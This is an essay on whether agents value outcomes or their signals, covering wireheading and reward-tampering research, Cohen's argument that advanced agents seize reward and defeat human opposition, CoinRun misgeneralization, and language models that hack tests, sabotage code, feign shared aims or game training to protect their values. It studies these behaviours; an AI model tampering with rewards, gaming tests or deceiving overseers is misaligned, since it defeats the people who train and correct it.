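Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to design an agent that would refuse the box. He began with the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He bases this belief on a model of the world, not on what he currently sees. A film may deceive his eyes for two hours, but it doesn't change his beliefs about his dogs.

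Hibbard's agent likewise works out its utility in two steps. It infers a model of the world from its whole history $h$ of actions and observations, then averages over the hidden events $z$ that could have occurred:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h)\,u(h,z)$$

In one of his examples, the world contains three true-or-false variables. They usually run through a cycle of seven combinations, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one variable takes the opposite of the value the cycle predicts. The agent observes only two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its observations with anything it likes. If it does this for a few steps and then stops, it finds that the cycle has usually continued in the meantime, so it infers that something outside its observations stores the cycle's current position.

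Once it has learned this, the agent doesn't interfere with its observations, because if it blocked them, it would gradually lose track of the cycle and its guesses would become no better than chance. In Hibbard's other example, the agent tries to predict a variable it can observe. It scores 0.875 on average if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it doesn't.

These are two examples rather than a general proof, and Hibbard points out that the agent values observation only for the information it provides. If the world were perfectly predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep watching. The designers also have to specify the valued thing before the agent has learned its model, and the specification may match nothing in that model, which is a version of the pointers problem. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the agent needs an accurate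 model, but that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

Hibbard's examples also leave out the false memory. His agent can falsify what it sees, but its history includes a true record of its actions, so it always knows when it has used the box. Similarly, Marta learns nothing from her feeling when she has the ordinary device, because she remembers buying it. The examples therefore show that an agent can value something other than its observations, but they don't show whether it values a fact or a well-founded belief about that fact.

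Another difficulty arises if the agent is still learning what is valuable. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an agent that wants the world to be in a good state but doesn't know which states are good, and treats rewards as evidence about this. Although this agent's values concern the world, it could still deceive itself by altering the rewards it learns from. When an agent takes control of its own reward signal, this is commonly called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains through a wire. The paper proposes restricting the agent's actions, using the agent's own beliefs to define the restriction, so that nobody has to list every form of tampering in advance.

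### Changing the measure and changing the evidence

An agent can raise its reward without doing its task by changing how the reward is calculated or by changing the information used in the calculation. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter address the first method in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. In their design, the agent predicts what would happen if it altered its reward function, but judges the result by its current function. Suppose that function rewards collecting diamonds, and the agent could rewrite it to reward collecting rocks, which are easier to find. A future full of rocks is worthless by the current function, so the agent has no reason to make the change. A brother who refuses a pill that would make him content with his sister's death does so for the same reason.

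This doesn't stop the agent from changing the evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the fuller paper on this work, describes an imaginary self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver and stops driving, because it can exploit the fault to appear to be at its destination. An agent rewarded for the number of diamonds it *appears* to have could likewise feed its reward function false observations of diamonds. Designers can remove this incentive by basing the reward on the agent's best estimate of the number of diamonds, given everything it knows, including that it tampered.

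| How the agent judges possible futures | Reason to change the reward function | Reason to falsify observations |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it would receive | Yes | Yes |
| By applying its current reward function to what it would observe | No | Yes |
| By applying its current reward function to its estimate of how things would be | No | No, unless it could also corrupt the estimate |

Here, an agent has an "incentive" to do something if doing it would serve the agent's goal. An agent in the top row might not notice that it could tamper, or might be unable to. An agent in the bottom row might still make bad choices because its reward function rewards the wrong thing.

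Like the stamp-collecting robot, all of these agents have values that somebody wrote into the mathematics. The results show that every kind of agent in Marta's table is possible, but we can't use them to predict which kind training would produce, because training on reward doesn't write a formula for judging futures directly into the learner.

### A number on a box and a number in a camera

Some researchers think that a sufficiently advanced learner would come to pursue its reward signal whatever its designers intended. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never separate the signal from what it refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation could prove it wrong.

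The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent views the box through a camera, and its reward is the number the camera shows. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number on the camera, so it has two hypotheses about which one its future rewards will match. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If it does, it gets a reward of 1 even though the box still displays a lower number, and from then on it tries to maximise the number on the camera.

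The full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its rewards, at least as well as a person would.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. This includes taking control of its reward.
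6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions concern what the agent would pursue, and the last two concern whether it would succeed. The fourth is easier to accept than it looks. In an example with made-up numbers, the agent earns a reward of 0.6 a day by improving the world and could earn 1 a day by holding up the paper if the camera hypothesis is true. Trying the paper wastes one day if the hypothesis is false and gains 0.4 a day afterwards if it is true. With 1,000 days left, the test is worthwhile even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.2%. An agent that cared only about today would need to think it at least 60% likely. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as a possible solution, though they have concerns about this and the other proposals they consider.

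Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's experience. For a program that has only been exposed to chess positions, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning might be much simpler than the hypothesis that it comes from a memory cell in a computer, because the program has no model of computers. Cohen accepts this, but expects agents doing useful work in the real world to already have a model of computers and cameras. Cohen also thinks that ruling out the camera hypothesis without evidence would be dogmatic.

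Another assumption, not on the list, is that the agent treats its rewards as information about its goal and wants whatever they have been tracking. In the terms used for the woman who wants to live in the freest country in Europe, this is a *de dicto* desire for whatever fits the description. If Marta were like this, she would treat her past feelings of lightness as clues to what she is supposed to want, and would be curious whether it was open borders or the lightness. Most people don't seem to approach their own values this way, and it isn't obvious that training on reward would make a machine do so.

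### Reward as a cause of learning

*Two notions of a goal* notes that Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimization target. In a 2022 essay, Turner proposed that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, rather than describing what an agent should want. On his account, what the agent ends up wanting depends on which thoughts were strengthened.

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens whatever leads it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later it learns that the button causes the reward and that it could press the button itself. But nothing in its training has made it care about pressing the button. If it wants the room tidy, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing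 it would make the AI more likely to press again and could turn it into one that wants to press buttons and doesn't tidy.

This idea about machines is close to Garson's view that pleasure can sustain a desire without being its object. It also explains why someone may not want a drug she has never taken. The drug's reward hasn't yet shaped her desires, and she may foresee that she wouldn't like the person she would become.

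Turner disputes the common reply that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner argues that the same reasoning would apply to anything that always accompanies the reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people don't usually care about that above all else.

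Cohen has replied with a different example, in which an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must notice what earns reward, guess why, and act on the guess. An agent that learned to do this in games could learn to do it elsewhere. A defender of Turner's view might say that the agent could play like this because it enjoys games or likes to win, as people do. Cohen thinks this makes no difference to what the agent will do. We can likewise predict that a man who climbs over the White House fence will be arrested without knowing why he climbed it.

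This is a good reply to the question of whether such agents would be dangerous, but it doesn't settle what they value for its own sake. An agent that pursues reward because it likes to win values winning, rather than reward, for its own sake. Cohen's argument gives us reason to expect that some capable agents will pursue their signals, but much less reason to think that they will value those signals for their own sake, and no reason to think that every agent must.

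The two researchers also have somewhat different agents in mind. In Cohen's formal model, the agent observes its rewards and plans to get more. Turner mainly discusses methods in which the reward adjusts the agent's decision-making during training, and the agent need not observe it. He accepts that AIXI, which plans explicitly for reward, would take control of its reward signal, but he doesn't think real learners resemble AIXI.

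Human motivation doesn't clearly support either side. Turner points out that people learn partly from reward and mostly don't devote their lives to it. Cohen objects that much human motivation is innate. For example, young people often feel attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded the attraction. We may therefore learn little from people about a machine that learns its goals only from reward. If Cohen is right, it is easier to believe that Marta values something besides her signals, because some of her motivation may not have come from them. Turner also guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza itself than eat pizza without enjoying it, so he isn't claiming that people are indifferent to their feelings.

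### Running past the coin

Training can also produce an agent that seems to pursue neither the intended goal nor the reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded an agent for getting the coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

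Getting the coin would have earned the reward, so an agent pursuing either the coin or the reward should have stopped for it. Instead, the agent acted as if it wanted to reach the end of the level, or just to go right. In another game from the same paper, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in levels where keys were scarce, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

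Similarly, Marta may have come to value open gates, which are neither her freedom nor a feeling. An agent's proxy can be something outside its head. Evidence that Marta doesn't want the feeling therefore wouldn't be enough to show that she wants to be free.

But it isn't clear that the CoinRun agent valued anything. *Secrets of the eliminati* discusses a simple robot that fires a laser at whatever looks blue to it. Nothing in the robot's program represents a goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world, though people who watch it may infer that goal by generalising roughly from its behaviour in a few situations. The CoinRun agent may similarly have learned to press "right" in most situations without comparing any futures. Its behaviour shows that training an agent on reward doesn't guarantee that it will be interested in reward. Showing that it valued the end of the level for its own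 sake would take evidence that it could represent the end of the level and choose among different ways of getting there.

### What trained language models pursue

Modern language models are a better test because they can represent both the task and the reward. Developers first train a model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as programming, where the model commonly receives reward when its program passes automatic tests. Models sometimes pass in ways their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write the answers the tests expect into its program without solving the problem.

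In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on real programming tasks where hacking was possible. As they expected, the model learned to hack. It also began to behave badly in ways the training had not rewarded, including sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims.

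An agent that valued only reward would have no obvious reason to sabotage code when no reward depended on it. The model seems to have learned something broader, perhaps that it is the sort of system that cheats. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but mostly without the other bad behaviour. The rewarded actions were much the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. The context in which it acted also mattered, as we would expect if rewards reinforce whatever the learner is representing at the time.

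In a later essay, Turner responds to critics who had suggested that reward hacking proved him wrong. He argues that people use the term for two different things. One is exploiting a badly specified task, as when a model writes down the expected answers. The other is trying to increase the reward number for its own sake. He thinks researchers have observed almost entirely the first kind. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model in stages from mild forms of gaming to rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view, though a model might also leave its reward function alone because other training discouraged tampering.

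The two kinds of behaviour aren't always easy to tell apart. Suppose someone asks a model to make a function return a low number, and the model rewrites the function so that it always does. The model has tampered with the measure of its success, but it has also followed the instruction literally. It could be aiming at any link in a chain much like the one from the guard's orders to Marta's lightness: the program works, the tests pass, the grader records a pass, and the reward goes up.

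In 2022, Turner thought it unlikely that thoughts about reward would be present early enough for training to strengthen them. Children, for example, care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He has since become less confident, because a language model has read a great deal about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Since the model already has the concept, training could make it value reward. He still predicts that this won't usually happen unless the developers aim for it.

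A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward terminally. It would be more informative to see how its behaviour changes when the links in the chain come apart:

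| What the model learns | If it values a working program | If it values passing the tests | If it values reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests will pass whatever it writes, and passing still earns reward | It writes a working program | It has no reason to try | It has no reason to try |
| Passing the tests no longer earns reward | It writes a working program | It makes the tests pass | It has no reason to try |
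| Only failing the tests earns reward | It writes a working program | It makes the tests pass | It makes the tests fail |

In practice, the model may not believe what the researchers tell it, or may keep doing what it did in training out of something like habit. A model usually gets no reward after training, but it may still act as if it were earning one. *Two notions of a goal* points out that such a system keeps choosing actions after it stops learning from feedback, whereas people do both all their lives.

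If an agent goes beyond the limits of a test to find out how its scorer works, that is some evidence that it cares about its score. But its motive would still be ambiguous. It could want a high score for its own sake, want a high score for some further use, or want to find out what the task really requires.

Turner has proposed a demanding test of his own view. He would count a system as seeking reward if it tried to influence the reward signal itself and, when it could either get more reward or complete the task, chose the reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. This behaviour would have to result from ordinary training rather than from instructions to maximise reward.

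A system that passed this test would be pursuing reward, but it might still not value reward for its own sake. Suppose a model values honesty for its own sake and believes that whenever it gets a low reward, further training will make it less honest. It would have a reason to seek high rewards during training even when this conflicted with its task, as a prisoner who wants only to be free may work hard to please the parole board. To find out whether the model valued reward for its own sake, researchers would have to convince it that further training would not change its values and see whether it still chose the reward.

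## Choices in which the thing and the feeling come apart

A choice can show whether Marta wants freedom or the feeling of it only if she can't have both. She also has to understand what she would be giving up, and nothing else important should differ between the options. Few real choices meet these conditions, so philosophers have mostly used imagined ones. Since 2010, researchers have presented some of these to hundreds of people.

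### What a refusal is supposed to show

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) asks whether we would spend our lives floating in a tank while electrodes gave us any experiences we wanted. A user might think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know she was in the tank. In Nozick's 1989 version, she enters for life and forgets agreeing to it. Other people can have machines too, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. Nozick expects most of us to refuse.

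The machine could give Marta a lifetime of open borders while her real government kept the gates locked. Like the device with the false memory, it would supply both the feeling of freedom and the belief that she was free. If she refuses, the argument about her terminal values goes like this:

1. Marta's experiences in the machine would be at least as good, by her own standards, as her experiences outside it.
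2. She understands this and believes it.
3. If she ultimately wanted only certain experiences of her own, she would have no reason to refuse.
4. She refuses for a reason, and not from habit or confusion.
5. So she ultimately wants something besides her own experiences.

This doesn't tell us what else she wants. Nozick suggests that we want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. He also says that a person in the machine wouldn't choose anything freely, which gives someone who values freedom a special reason to stay out. But Marta might refuse because she wants to see her actual sister.

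Nozick also imagines other machines, including a result machine that produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. It could open the border without Marta having to campaign. If she were content with that, she presumably wanted the border open, and if she still felt she had missed something, she may also have wanted to help open it. Nozick objects that such machines live our lives for us.

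Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasures and pains make a person's life go better or worse for her. That argument needs an extra step from what people want to what is good for them. The argument against psychological hedonism doesn't need this step. Because psychological hedonism is a claim about what everyone ultimately wants, even a small minority of genuine refusals would refute it. But most of the surveys ask what someone *should* choose for their own good, and people's answers may differ from what they want for themselves.

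### Already in the machine

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed Nozick's question. In the version The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

De Brigard told one group of participants that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, a second group that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third group nothing about their real lives. Each group had about 24 people. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% preferred the machine to prison and 50% preferred it to Monaco. When De Brigard told another group only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

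De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he returns to this explanation and adds risk aversion.

The prison result is weak evidence for or against hedonism, because someone can value reality and still not want to spend her life in a cell. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the participants turned down both reality and a millionaire's life, which is presumably more pleasant than the average participant's. They seem neither to have cared much about reality nor to have been maximising pleasure. They may have been biased, or they may not have wanted to lose the people they knew. Basil Smith (2011) argued for the second explanation, since wanting to keep a spouse or a home isn't obviously irrational.

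### Choosing for Boris

Participants who already have one of the two lives could favour it for that reason. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to reduce this effect by asking people to choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to pick one life permanently, and will forget the choice. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else.

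Weijers gave seven scenarios to first-year philosophy and marketing students, with each student answering only one. Four of the scenarios show how the answers changed as he removed possible sources of bias:

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original wording | 16% |
| A revised wording, choosing for oneself | about 32% |
| The revised wording, choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
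| A stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | about 55% |

The revised wording was meant to reduce distrust of the machine, partly by telling participants that they had tried one before. Such distrust is common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that ignored his stipulations, for example that it might break down. But this can't explain most of the refusals. Of the 79 students who answered Nozick's version, 66 refused. If we discard a third of the refusals, 44 people still refuse and 13 accept, a majority of 77%. (The reasons people write down may not be their real ones, so this is only a rough check.)

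Status quo bias seems to explain less than De Brigard suggested. Making the status quo neutral, in the last row, moved the answers by about 12 percentage points, out of a total shift of about 40. Choosing for a stranger moved them by another 12. Weijers interprets this second change as a reduction in bias too, but there is a different explanation. Marta knows that she cares about being free but nothing about what Boris cares about, and pleasure is a safe thing to want for a stranger. So she could sensibly refuse the machine for herself and recommend it to him.

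In the version most favourable to the machine, about 45% chose reality even though the machine's experiences were "vastly more enjoyable". The 55% who chose the machine need not be hedonists, because, as Rowland points out, someone may think that reality matters but that a great deal of extra pleasure matters more.

### Equal pleasure, absent friends and a pill

Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

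The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious flaw that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. It also objects that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even a person who is 99% sure that only pleasure is good for us should choose it, in case that view is wrong. Rowland replies that people who thought the choice made no difference should have divided about evenly, and that only one of the 73 said they would have ticked a "no difference" box.

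The objection that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality is stronger against the argument about well-being than against the argument about desire. Someone hedges in this way only if she wants whatever turns out to be good for her. If she ultimately wanted only pleasure, she would have nothing to hedge against. Still, Rowland's participants were advising somebody else, and they gave up nothing for reality, so the result can't show how much they valued it.

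In a survey of 140 Americans reported in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would provide enhanced versions of their favourite people. Among another 101 people, who read that their friends and family had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, 68% said they should accept.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) concludes that reality matters less to people than other people do. That may be right, but it gives hedonism little support. The machine offered the *experience* of friends and family in both versions, so anyone who refused the first machine in order to keep them must have wanted the actual people. Life without them could also be so lonely that the machine's extra pleasure became harder to resist, but a person who cared only about her own experiences should have accepted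 the machine both times, provided she trusted it. The remaining 32% were willing to give up a more enjoyable life even after they had lost everyone they knew, although some of them may have distrusted the machine.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. About 29% of their participants chose the machine, while 53% chose the pill. The pill changes how a person feels but not what she perceives, so she can go on living in the real world with her real friends. The difference in results therefore needn't mean that people mainly dislike tanks and electrodes. If Marta took such a pill after emigrating, she would feel light at every border and would still be free to cross it. Her choice would be evidence that she doesn't much mind whether her feelings fit the facts, but not that she values only the signal, because she wouldn't be giving up her freedom to get it.

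These surveys seem to show that distrust, attachment to the familiar and worry about other people account for many refusals, perhaps about half, but not all. Some of these explanations help hedonists less than others. Fear that the machine will break is a hedonistic reason to refuse. But a person who keeps her present life merely because it is her present life is not maximising her pleasure, whether or not we call that a bias.

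### Distaste at the thought of plugging in

Nozick anticipated that people might refuse because the decision itself would upset them, and he asks what a few moments of distress matter compared with a lifetime of bliss. Suppose the machine would add 2 units of pleasure a day for 40 years, or 29,200 units in total, and deciding to enter would cause Marta 100 units of distress. To refuse for that reason, she would have to count future pleasure at less than about a third of one percent of its full value. Hardly anyone neglects the future that much, though people do sometimes put off going to the dentist, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

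Sober and Wilson, who are not hedonists themselves, gave the hedonist a better reply in *Unto Others*. Marta has to decide now, and how she feels *while* she considers the options may determine her choice. The thought of the tank disgusts her and the thought of staying out is a relief, so she stays out. She never adds up the decades of pleasure, or if she does, the total doesn't move her.

To test this, we could offer her a pill that removes the distaste immediately, before she enters the machine:

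| What Marta ultimately wants | The machine alone | The pill, then the machine |
|---|---|---|
| To be free | Refuses | Refuses |
| As much pleasure as possible over her life | Accepts | Accepts |
| To stop feeling distaste now | Refuses | Accepts |

If Marta refuses both offers, the hedonist can say that the thought of the pill disgusts her too. Like the appeal to micro-pleasure, this reply can be made about any choice, so no further offer could rule it out. But he then has to say that Marta feels disgust at exactly the offers that would leave her unfree, so his theory predicts the same choices as the theory that she values freedom.

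It matters whether Marta refuses because she feels distaste or in order to avoid feeling it. If the distaste is only the cause, she has what Moore called a pleasant thought (here an unpleasant one), and she is rejecting captivity. She may well feel distaste *because* she wants to be free. Nozick asks why anyone would feel distress at a decision that was best by her own standards. Other answers are possible, such as a horror of electrodes, but they wouldn't explain why she also objects to a painless pill that offers false happiness.

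If her aim is to end the distaste, any way of ending it should satisfy her, including thinking about something else and signing the form. A person who carefully imagines life in the tank, keeps the unpleasant thought in mind and then refuses isn't behaving like someone who just wants the thought to go away. The hedonist would also have to say that she cares about her feelings now but not over the next 40 years, which is very different from what most hedonists defend.

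So the reply is right that a refusal doesn't strictly prove what Marta values. But if no offer of pleasant feelings could satisfy her unless it also left her free, it would be misleading to say she values only the signal.

### Outcomes nobody will report

Someone who refuses to enter the machine gives up pleasure that might never have come. A more demanding test is whether she would choose something that is certain to make her feel worse.

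Suppose a doctor gives a mother two options. In one, her son recovers from an illness and lives happily abroad, but she believes for the rest of her life that he died. In the other, he lives in misery, but cheerful forged letters convince her that he is well. She will forget the choice as soon as she makes it. Most parents would probably say that they would choose the son's recovery, even though it would bring them years of grief.

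This case avoids several problems with the machine. Neither option preserves the status quo, the mother stays in the real world either way, and she can't be hoping that grief will feel better than promised. She also won't learn that she did the right thing, so she can't be choosing in order to feel proud later. The hedonist can appeal only to how she feels at the moment of choosing, and we can make that moment as short as we like.

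Her answer is hypothetical, though, and it is easy to say that one would sacrifice oneself for a child. Real choices of this kind are rarer, but people do pay for life insurance that will benefit their families only after they themselves are dead. They may be buying peace of mind, but that does not seem to be all they want, since few would instead hire a hypnotist to convince them that they were insured, even if he charged less.

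Nozick gives a similar example in which the deceived person is the child. He says we wouldn't want our children to have satisfying lives that depended on deceptions they never detected, with friends who mocked their work in private and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful. The child would feel fine, and so would we if nobody told us. Our wish for the child therefore seems to be about what is actually happening.

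In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. Strong habits and duties could explain what parents choose for their children, regardless of what the parents value, but Parfit has no such history with the stranger. He also can't want her success in order to enjoy hearing of it, because he knows he won't hear of it.

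But he doesn't have to act on this desire, so it is harder to tell how strong it is. It would be more revealing if he could post a letter recommending her for a job, though he might do that for the warm feeling he would have as it dropped into the box. We could ask whether he would be just as content to post a blank sheet if he were made to think it was the letter. He would presumably say no, and a hedonist has to treat that answer as another case of present distaste.

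### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent many years testing such explanations with real choices. According to Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis" implies that people who feel strong empathy for someone are more likely to help her. On the altruistic reading, they want her to be better off for her own sake. Batson compared this reading with a series of egoistic ones, each naming a benefit the helper might want.

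One such benefit is escape from an upsetting sight. Batson and his colleagues had participants watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks, and gave them the chance to take her place. They told some participants that they could soon leave, and others that they would have to keep watching. If people help only to stop their own discomfort, those who can leave should mostly do so. Participants with little empathy did mostly leave when they could, but those with strong empathy usually helped even when leaving was easy.

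Another possibility is that people who feel empathy help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. This is the closest Batson came to Marta's question, since it separates wanting someone's situation to improve from wanting the pleasure of learning that it has. He and his colleagues published three experiments on it in 1991.

In one experiment, participants had a chance to help a person in need. The experimenters told some that they would later hear how the person was doing, and told others that they would not. Participants with strong empathy helped at least as readily when they expected no news, whereas those with little empathy helped less. If empathic people helped in order to enjoy the news, they too should have helped less when they expected none.

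The other two experiments didn't involve helping. Participants heard about someone in difficulty and were given an estimated 20%, 50% or 80% chance that her situation would soon improve. They could then choose between an update on her and an interview with somebody else. If they wanted the joy of good news, their interest in the update should have risen steadily with the chance of good news. Participants with strong empathy didn't show this pattern.

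These results count against the idea that empathic people help for the pleasure of hearing that they succeeded, but they don't exclude every reward. A participant who never hears the outcome can still feel pleased at the moment of helping, or imagine the other person's relief. She may also help to avoid guilt, or because she expects the memory of a stranger in trouble to bother her even after she leaves the room. Participants who wanted to know how someone was doing may have wanted to end their own uncertainty.

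Batson's experiments were about concern for other people, not freedom. If they show that people can desire another person's welfare for its own sake, psychological hedonism is false. But Marta could care about her sister for her sister's sake and still want freedom only for the feeling of lightness it brings.

### Rewards that can always be added

Sober and Wilson accept that Batson refuted some simple forms of egoism. They argue that more complicated forms survive, because a defender of egoism can always propose another internal reward, such as a warm feeling or relief from guilt. They compare someone who helps for the sake of such rewards to a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping people. The addict isn't an altruist, and they think this would still be true if the euphoria came from helping itself.

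Brunero thinks this comparison fails. He distinguishes wanting something as a means from having a desire that happens to be a means. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes his health will make her mother happy, so a further goal explains her desire. Barry wants his father to be healthy, and *wanting* this gives Barry a warm feeling. But Barry may have no belief about where the feeling comes from, so he can't be wanting his father's health in order to get it.

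The addict is like Alice in that he helps because he believes it will get him heroin. According to Brunero, most people who enjoy helping are more like Barry. An internal reward is therefore evidence of a desire's effects, or perhaps of why it persists, but not of what the person ultimately wants. Garson later drew a similar distinction between two types of hedonism.

Internal rewards can still be a person's goal. Some people know that volunteering cheers them up and go for that reason. Others may be guided by such a belief without admitting it. But by Brunero's argument, the egoist has to show that people hold this belief and are guided by it, not just that they have a pleasant feeling.

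The other common reply to Sober and Wilson appeals to simplicity. The altruistic hypothesis explains all of Batson's results in the same way, while the egoist has to name one reward after another as the experiments exclude them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three results had a probability of 0.8 under altruism and 0.4 under egoism. The results together would favour altruism by a factor of $2^3 = 8$. The egoist can afterwards choose a version of egoism that predicted all three results. But if only one of eight equally plausible versions did so, that version started with just an eighth of egoism's total probability, so choosing it afterwards doesn't recover the support egoism lost.

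How much this should persuade someone depends on how likely they thought egoism was beforehand. Someone who originally thought egoism nine times as likely as altruism would still think it slightly more likely, at odds of 9 to 8. The calculation also requires the three results to be independent, and they may not be. If strong empathy makes people expect to feel guilty, avoiding that guilt could be the hidden reward in every experiment.

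The egoist's position is strongest when each experiment removes only one reward. A participant who can easily leave may still help in order to avoid guilt, and one who will hear no news of the person in need may help in order to escape a distressing memory. A better test would remove all the known rewards at once. For example, empathic participants could choose between actually helping someone and taking a harmless drug that would leave them calm, free of guilt and convinced that they had helped. An ethics committee would probably not approve this experiment, but an egoist who thinks people help only for such feelings should expect participants to take the drug.

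## Whether introspection can tell the two apart

Marta can run such an experiment in her imagination by picturing a life in which nobody would ever stop her at a border but she never felt light about it, and noticing whether that life still appeals to her. She seems well placed to judge. She knows she likes tea without counting how often she orders it, and a friend would need very good evidence to convince her that she had preferred coffee all along. If she knows so directly what attracts her, she may also know whether it is freedom or the feeling of it.

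### The pull of an imagined thing

Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, recommends that people find out what they value by imagining various things and noticing which ones produce a yearning, a sense that they would be more complete with them. He calls this "yumminess", and feels it when he imagines a mathematical theory of how minds are organised, a great night of dancing, or sitting alone on his balcony watching the city. He contrasts what people value in this sense with what others have told them to value, which they may not yearn for at all.

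Wentworth thinks the pull measures a value but isn't the thing valued. It is like a thermometer that a cook reads to find out about the soup. When a commenter asks whether our values are the feelings or the things in the world that trigger them, he replies that, loosely speaking, they are the things, and "definitely not the feelings themselves". But noticing the pull wouldn't by itself establish this. Marta would find that the thought of an open border attracts her, but not whether she is drawn to the border itself or to the lightness she expects to feel there.

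The method also takes some skill. When Wentworth imagines his theory of minds, he first feels a mild "ugh", because he has tried to build one and failed. He feels the yearning only when he sets that aside and pictures the finished theory. One commenter considers helping sick friends one of his values, but the thought of buying and delivering groceries for one just annoys him. Perhaps he is imagining the errand and should be imagining his friend with something to eat. If the commenter still feels no pull, Wentworth seems committed to saying that he doesn't value helping, even if he helps every time.

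Another commenter objects that some values are abstract, and that a quick emotional reaction often doesn't show whether an imagined scene satisfies them. A person may have to reason for a while before she sees that an attractive future violates something she cares about, and without that reasoning she will notice only the attraction. For example, Marta may feel no more pull toward a scene in which 200,000 political prisoners go home than toward one in which 2,000 do, though she would be appalled at the suggestion that the difference didn't matter. The commenter prefers the weaker claim that the pull is evidence of how some parts of the brain value the imagined thing, as long as the person has imagined everything relevant about it.

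This objection matters here because the method is probably more sensitive to feelings than to freedom. Marta can imagine the lightness by remembering it. To imagine being free, she has to think about what would happen if she tried to leave in many circumstances, most of which will never arise. She is likely to picture an open gate instead, which is only a sign of freedom. If the feeling attracts her much more than being free does, that may be because the feeling is easier to imagine.

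### Looking at the border instead

Some philosophers think that people usually learn what they want without looking inside themselves. They start from a remark by Gareth Evans about belief. If someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and governments, not about your own mind. If you conclude that there will be a war, you report that you believe it. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge "transparent", because the person looks through a question about her mind to a question about the world.

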